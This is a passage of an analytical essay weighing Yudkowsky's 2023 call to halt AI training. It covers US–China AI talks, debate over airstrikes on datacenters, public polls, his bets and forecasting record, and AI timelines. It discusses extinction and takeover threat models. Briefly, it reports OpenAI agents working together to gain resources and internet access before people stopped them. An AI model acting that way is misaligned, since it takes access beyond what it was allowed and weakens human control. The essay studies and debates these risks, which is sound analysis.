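None of the accord's reported terms limits the size of a training run, and Trump used the same occasion to support a rapid expansion of datacenters. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, without details. Amodei, who has asked for binding rules, signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. From Yudkowsky's point of view, the accord is weak in the way every voluntary scheme is, because a company can break its promise when a competitor pulls ahead.

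### Summits and the US–China channel

International diplomacy on AI safety began seven months after the essay. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against too much regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. None of these meetings produced a binding limit on AI training.

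China and the United States matter most, because a treaty without either would leave one of the two leading developers free to continue training. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

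Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that the summit as a whole brought no major breakthroughs.

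Officials had planned to settle some of this in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists possible topics: a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a role for more countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

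It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House promised a session "by November 2026", while China's State Council promised one "in November 2026". Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but it mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what that meant. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reported one firmer result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

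This is more than many people would have expected from Trump and Xi, and it could help with another incident like the one in July. However, it does not limit training. If Yudkowsky is right that the first failure of a superhuman AI would kill everyone, a warning would probably come too late to help.

Yudkowsky also wanted governments to treat anyone who talked of arms races as a fool, but American officials still talk of one. The Trump administration called its AI strategy of July 2025 "Winning the Race", and Bessent described the United States and China as competing for AI supremacy while promoting the dialogue. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Xi's visit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down appeals for closer cooperation. China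 presents itself as more willing, which commits it to little as long as nobody proposes a binding limit. Its foreign ministry wants to continue the dialogue but have the United Nations lead on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Enforcement by force

No state has attacked a datacenter to limit AI. Iranian drones damaged Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, but Iran was retaliating against its enemies and their partners in the Gulf. The attacks therefore do not count towards this demand, though they show that a government at war may regard a datacenter as a target.

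Readers began arguing about the airstrike as soon as the essay appeared. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, one reader wrote that the plan makes sense for somebody who puts the chance of doom above 99% but is "absolutely insane" for somebody who puts it below 20%. A rough calculation supports this. If an enforced treaty would halve the chance that AI kills everyone, and a nuclear war is counted as equally bad, then at 99% the treaty would be worth having even if it raised the chance of nuclear war by almost 50 percentage points. At 5%, the median answer in Grace's survey of AI researchers, it would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of war by more than 2.5 points.

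Yudkowsky would reject the second assumption. He wrote in TIME that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, presumably because some people would survive the exchange. This ranking strengthens the case for the treaty at any given estimate of the danger, but someone who thinks extinction by AI is very unlikely still has no reason to risk a war over it. People therefore disagree about airstrikes mostly because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

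His defenders on the forum pointed out that neither the Osirak attack nor Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria led to war. Another reader answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. But Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and by the following March they were fighting a much larger war with Iran.

A related objection is that China would never agree to a treaty, because its leaders have made AI a national goal, and that enforcing one against China by bombing would be suicidal. Yudkowsky wrote that, before any use of force, China would have to be convinced that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He argued that no country gains by building an AI that kills everyone. One forum reader made the same point by saying that the Chinese leaders "aren't suicidal". This reply depends on persuading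 both governments that the danger is real, and so far neither has acted as though it believes that the next large training run could kill its own citizens.

Even a willing coalition would have to detect violations. That's feasible for the largest clusters, which need chips from a handful of manufacturers and enough electricity to be hard to hide. It becomes harder as algorithms improve and smaller clusters become dangerous, which is why MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research. Restricting research is far more intrusive than counting chips, and probably harder to verify. The draft lets members respond to a violation in stages, starting with measures such as sanctions and ending, after many steps, with the destruction of hardware that the TIME essay threatened.

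### What the public wanted

Yudkowsky found one reason for hope in 2023. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they often answered "maybe we should not build AGI, then". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He thought this response was saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

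Polls suggest that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of public feeling. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 17 to 20 September 2026, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow the development of AI, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, about 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so its wording may be slanted, but its question is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

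Neither poll shows support for Yudkowsky's whole proposal, which asked people to accept closed datacenters and some risk of war. A person can want slower progress because of jobs, electricity bills or fraud, and gives up nothing by telling a pollster so. Yudkowsky wrote that governments would act on such a large demand only if policymakers realized that their own children would otherwise die. Opinion has moved far enough that Trump felt he had to gather the companies at the White House, but he asked them only for voluntary action.

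### How much credit for the forecast?

Yudkowsky wrote, "I do not expect that policy proposal to be adopted," and it has not been. Large training runs continue, no government has capped their size, and the strongest rules in force add duties without stopping anyone from training a model. Yudkowsky gets almost no credit for this forecast under the scoring rule, because hardly anyone expected otherwise.

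Yudkowsky would deserve credit now if he had predicted that no major government would cap training compute at any level, or require a licence for large runs, before the end of 2026. That was a more open question in 2023. Altman suggested licences for powerful models to the US Senate that May, and Biden's order followed in October. But Yudkowsky predicted only that governments would reject his own, far more extreme plan. They would probably have rejected it whether or not he was right about the danger, so its failure is no evidence that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

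## How soon did it imply disaster, and what does survival to 2026 show?

Yudkowsky gave no date for the disaster, and he wrote in TIME that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when". But the passage about the child's lost tooth implies a rough date. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so a child who lost one in March 2023 will turn 18 in about 2035. Anyone who thinks she won't grow up must expect the disaster by then.

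His confidence is harder to judge, because he described grief and gave no probability. Near the end of the essay, though, he wrote that if governments did everything he asked, there would be "a chance that maybe" the child would live, so he presumably thought she had very little chance otherwise. Children who were six in March 2023 are now nine or ten, so the implied forecast cannot be tested yet.

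### Other statements on timing

Most of his other remarks point to the same period or a little earlier. In December 2022 he guessed on Twitter that AGI would take "surprisingly long from here", and that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. Such a child would start kindergarten in 2028 or 2029, so he was treating five or six years as a long time. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023 he advised young people not to expect a long life, though he added that nobody knows when the end will come.

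*2023 in AI predictions*, a list on the forum LessWrong, includes two more of his remarks from that year. In one, he suggested that the last people who would ever be employable at intellectual work were born in 2016 or 2020, which points to the mid-2030s. In the other, he asked who could still imagine a newborn going to college in 2040, 17 years later. In February 2024, he told a Guardian journalist that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two or ten.

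MIRI's published ranges are wider, and they concern when superintelligence will arrive, not when people will die. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* (2024), MIRI said it would not be surprised if superintelligence came in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues were unwilling to rule out the next year or two, and wrote that they would be "moderately surprised" if it took two decades.

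According to all these statements, today's children are in danger, and most place the danger before 2040. But they include hardly any probabilities and concern different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the time until an AI has certain abilities, the time until people can no longer change course, and the time until everyone is dead. Superhuman AI could arrive by 2030, as Yudkowsky's remarks suggest, without having killed anyone by then.

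### The bets

Yudkowsky has also bet that badly aligned AI will end the world by 1 January 2030. The economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if he loses. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. Caplan paid first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended.

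The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He commented under Caplan's post that it did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he half-jokingly wanted Caplan's luck on the side of survival. Financially, the bet is a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% a year above inflation. An ordinary loan would also go unrepaid if the world ended, so a pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate elsewhere should do so, however likely he thinks the end is.

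Readers raised the same objection to a 2024 bet, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn directed the €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group, and owes twice that, plus inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He said he had trouble getting bank loans and mainly wanted to show how serious he was.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports making a second bet, also due in 2030, and remarks that he has never met an AI pessimist who was borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 60%, and someone who believes that must still plan to repay the debt. Caplan's point has more force against someone like Yudkowsky, who puts the chance at 99%, but Yudkowsky's estimate has no date, so even he could not count on doom arriving before a loan came due.

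A reader of Caplan's 2017 post described a more informative bet. The reader had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. This bet has no deadline and directly tests the essay's central forecast. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky loses money on average if the chance of someone creating such an AI and the world surviving is above 1%.

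### When is an AI "too powerful"?

The central forecast is untested because it concerns an AI much more capable than people at nearly all skilled work, and nobody has built one yet. The best systems of December 2026 do a great deal of skilled work but don't meet that condition.

Barnett and his colleagues complain that the outlook is unfalsifiable, and their complaint is strongest on this point. "Too powerful" might mean "powerful enough to kill everyone", which would make the forecast true by definition. Whenever people survived a new AI, a defender could say that it had not been powerful enough. Yudkowsky left room for this when he wrote that the key thresholds "may not be obvious".

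However, other passages of the essay describe the condition without mentioning the result. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture an alien civilization that thinks at millions of times human speed. Bensinger and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. People can judge whether a system fits these descriptions before they know whether it will kill anyone.

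Barnett has suggested a test that doesn't require judging intelligence, in a prediction market called *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*. The test begins when advanced AI systems earn a larger share of world output than human workers do. Traders gave a 46% chance that Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong if some people were still alive within 24 months of that point.

Economists could measure Barnett's condition, but an AI might take over most paid work without being superhuman at science or strategy. Two years may also be too short. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a superintelligent AI kills people in 2030, only after it has built enough industry of its own. A fair test would allow several years and also require superhuman ability in science and strategy.

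Because Yudkowsky named no threshold, nothing that present systems do can count against his forecast, though years of life alongside superhuman AI still could. For the same reason, he can't count the growth of AI since 2023 as confirmation.

Some critics think that people would survive even if the condition came true. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, assumes that superintelligence is possible and could have bad goals, but doubts that it could kill everyone soon. Kaveh, a physicist, argues that we can't be sure a superintelligence would win without knowing how, as we can with a much stronger chess player, because machines must haul material around the globe and nobody can prepare a worldwide attack without being noticed. This is a good reason to doubt the "shortly" in Yudkowsky's forecast, but a weaker reason to expect survival in the long run, since an AI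 that people trusted could have them build its factories openly.

Evidence about individual steps of the argument can arrive before superhuman AI does. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026), which reviews the first year after the book came out, describes how OpenAI's agents worked together to gain resources and internet access.

This resembles what Bensinger and colleagues expect of any capable system that pursues a goal, since more resources and less interference help with almost every goal. It supports that step of the argument but not the final step, because people stopped the agents. The three authors offered free copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Their title describes the year as one year closer to disaster, though a critic could cite it as another year that everybody survived.

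### How much does survival count?

A small calculation shows how much survival so far should change anyone's mind. Suppose the chance of extinction by the end of 2035 is 90% on view A and 5% on view B. These numbers are illustrative, not Yudkowsky's. If the yearly risk is constant, the chance of surviving the first *t* years out of *T* is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*), where *p* is the chance of extinction over the whole period. The period from the essay to the end of 2035 is about 12.8 years, of which 3.7 have passed. The chance of surviving this long was therefore 0.1^(3.7/12.8), or about 0.51, on view A and about 0.99 on view B.

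The chance of surviving to 2026 was 0.99 under view B and 0.51 under view A, so survival favours view B by about 1.9 to 1. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give view A about 34%. But if all the danger under view A comes after 2026, because nobody would have superhuman AI before then, survival so far was almost equally likely under both views and favours neither.

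| People are still alive in | View A, constant risk | View A, all risk after 2026 | View B | Odds for B over A, constant risk | Odds for B over A, all risk after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.9 to 1 | About even |
| End of 2030 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 3.9 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| End of 2035 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |

Yudkowsky's position is closer to the version in which the danger comes late, because he tied extinction to superhuman AI. But he gave a child only a "fair chance" of reaching kindergarten, so he must have seen some risk in the first few years, and survival to 2026 counts slightly against him. Survival to 2030 would count for more, and survival to 2035 for much more.

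People can only ever see a forecast of extinction fail, because no one would be alive to see it come true. Every such forecast whose date has passed is therefore wrong, however good the forecasters were. Some people conclude that survival is no evidence at all, since survivors would observe it whichever view was correct. If they are right, the odds in the table should all be even.

### Yudkowsky's record

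Because survival settles little, critics have turned to Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) says he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer compares this with Malthus and the Y2K scare, but adds that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

In a 2022 forum post, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI made the fullest case against giving Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other established researchers. Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the risk for longer than anyone else and had invented many of the arguments. But he wrote that Yudkowsky had made some dramatic and overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. He added that it matters a great deal whether the chance of everyone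 dying soon is 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel admitted that he had picked his examples selectively. Some readers thought the nanotechnology forecast was no more telling than a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that few young people conclude that a new technology will kill everyone within a decade and then work for years to prevent it. He added that the forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one.

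Another reader objected that pioneers always have mixed records, because people who make no large claims never get any wrong. The reader thought people should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously, but not about exact probabilities. Garfinkel largely agreed with that distinction, and it seems right. It doesn't undermine the essay's argument, but it leaves little reason to accept the 99% figure on Yudkowsky's authority.

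*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* examines a single long debate, which avoids the problem of selective examples. From 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it far surpassed everything else within weeks or hours. The reviewer took the predictions they had made along the way that events had since tested, and asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by the results.

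Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, was not a promising route to AI, and probably right that AI would come before computer copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge, so improvements would spread easily between projects. He was also right that progress would need enormous computing power, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The reviewer judged that Hanson did "a little better".

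These errors matter for the essay because, if progress needs large datacenters and spreads between companies, a single AI is less likely to leap ahead unnoticed, and people are more likely to get the second try that Yudkowsky rules out. He seems to have changed his mind about computing power by 2023, since a ceiling on training compute makes sense only if compute matters. Hanson's own forecast of the pace of AI progress has aged badly, though. *2023 in AI predictions* quotes him as expecting AI to need "centuries" to surpass people at almost all tasks.

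Yudkowsky also had a clear success in a public disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which earns Yudkowsky about one bit under the scoring rule. He would have earned more if he had given probabilities for more of his forecasts.

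### Forecasts in late 2026

Many forecasters now expect superhuman AI within the period the essay implied. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by moving their forecasts earlier.

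They now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would come close to meeting the essay's condition.

The group's forecasts have changed considerably this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's fastest model put the probability of the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report at under 4%. Since one report changed the forecasts this much, they could change back.

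Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, although he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only somewhat below 50%. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

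Ege Erdil, one of Barnett's co-authors, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion on Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts, though it can't settle the matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against the previous 18 months and found that experts, the public and forecasters with excellent records in other fields had all expected slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Yudkowsky will deserve some credit for timing if superhuman AI arrives by about 2030, because the researchers in Grace's late-2023 survey gave machines only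 a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Its arrival by then would not show that such AI kills everyone.

Estimates of the danger itself vary more, partly because they measure different things. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for all humans dying within a decade. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes a broader estimate from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI will have left people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself calls a loss of control during 2027 realistic but unlikely.

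Bensinger and colleagues report that MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. The New York Times (2025) reports in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing the paper's reporter at 99.5%.

If Patel is right about 2030, somebody will meet the essay's condition when the six-year-olds of 2023 are in their early teens, and the central forecast could be tested well before 2040. If full automation doesn't come until 2040, those children will probably grow up before the condition is met. The essay's implied date would then be wrong, but its central forecast would still be untested.
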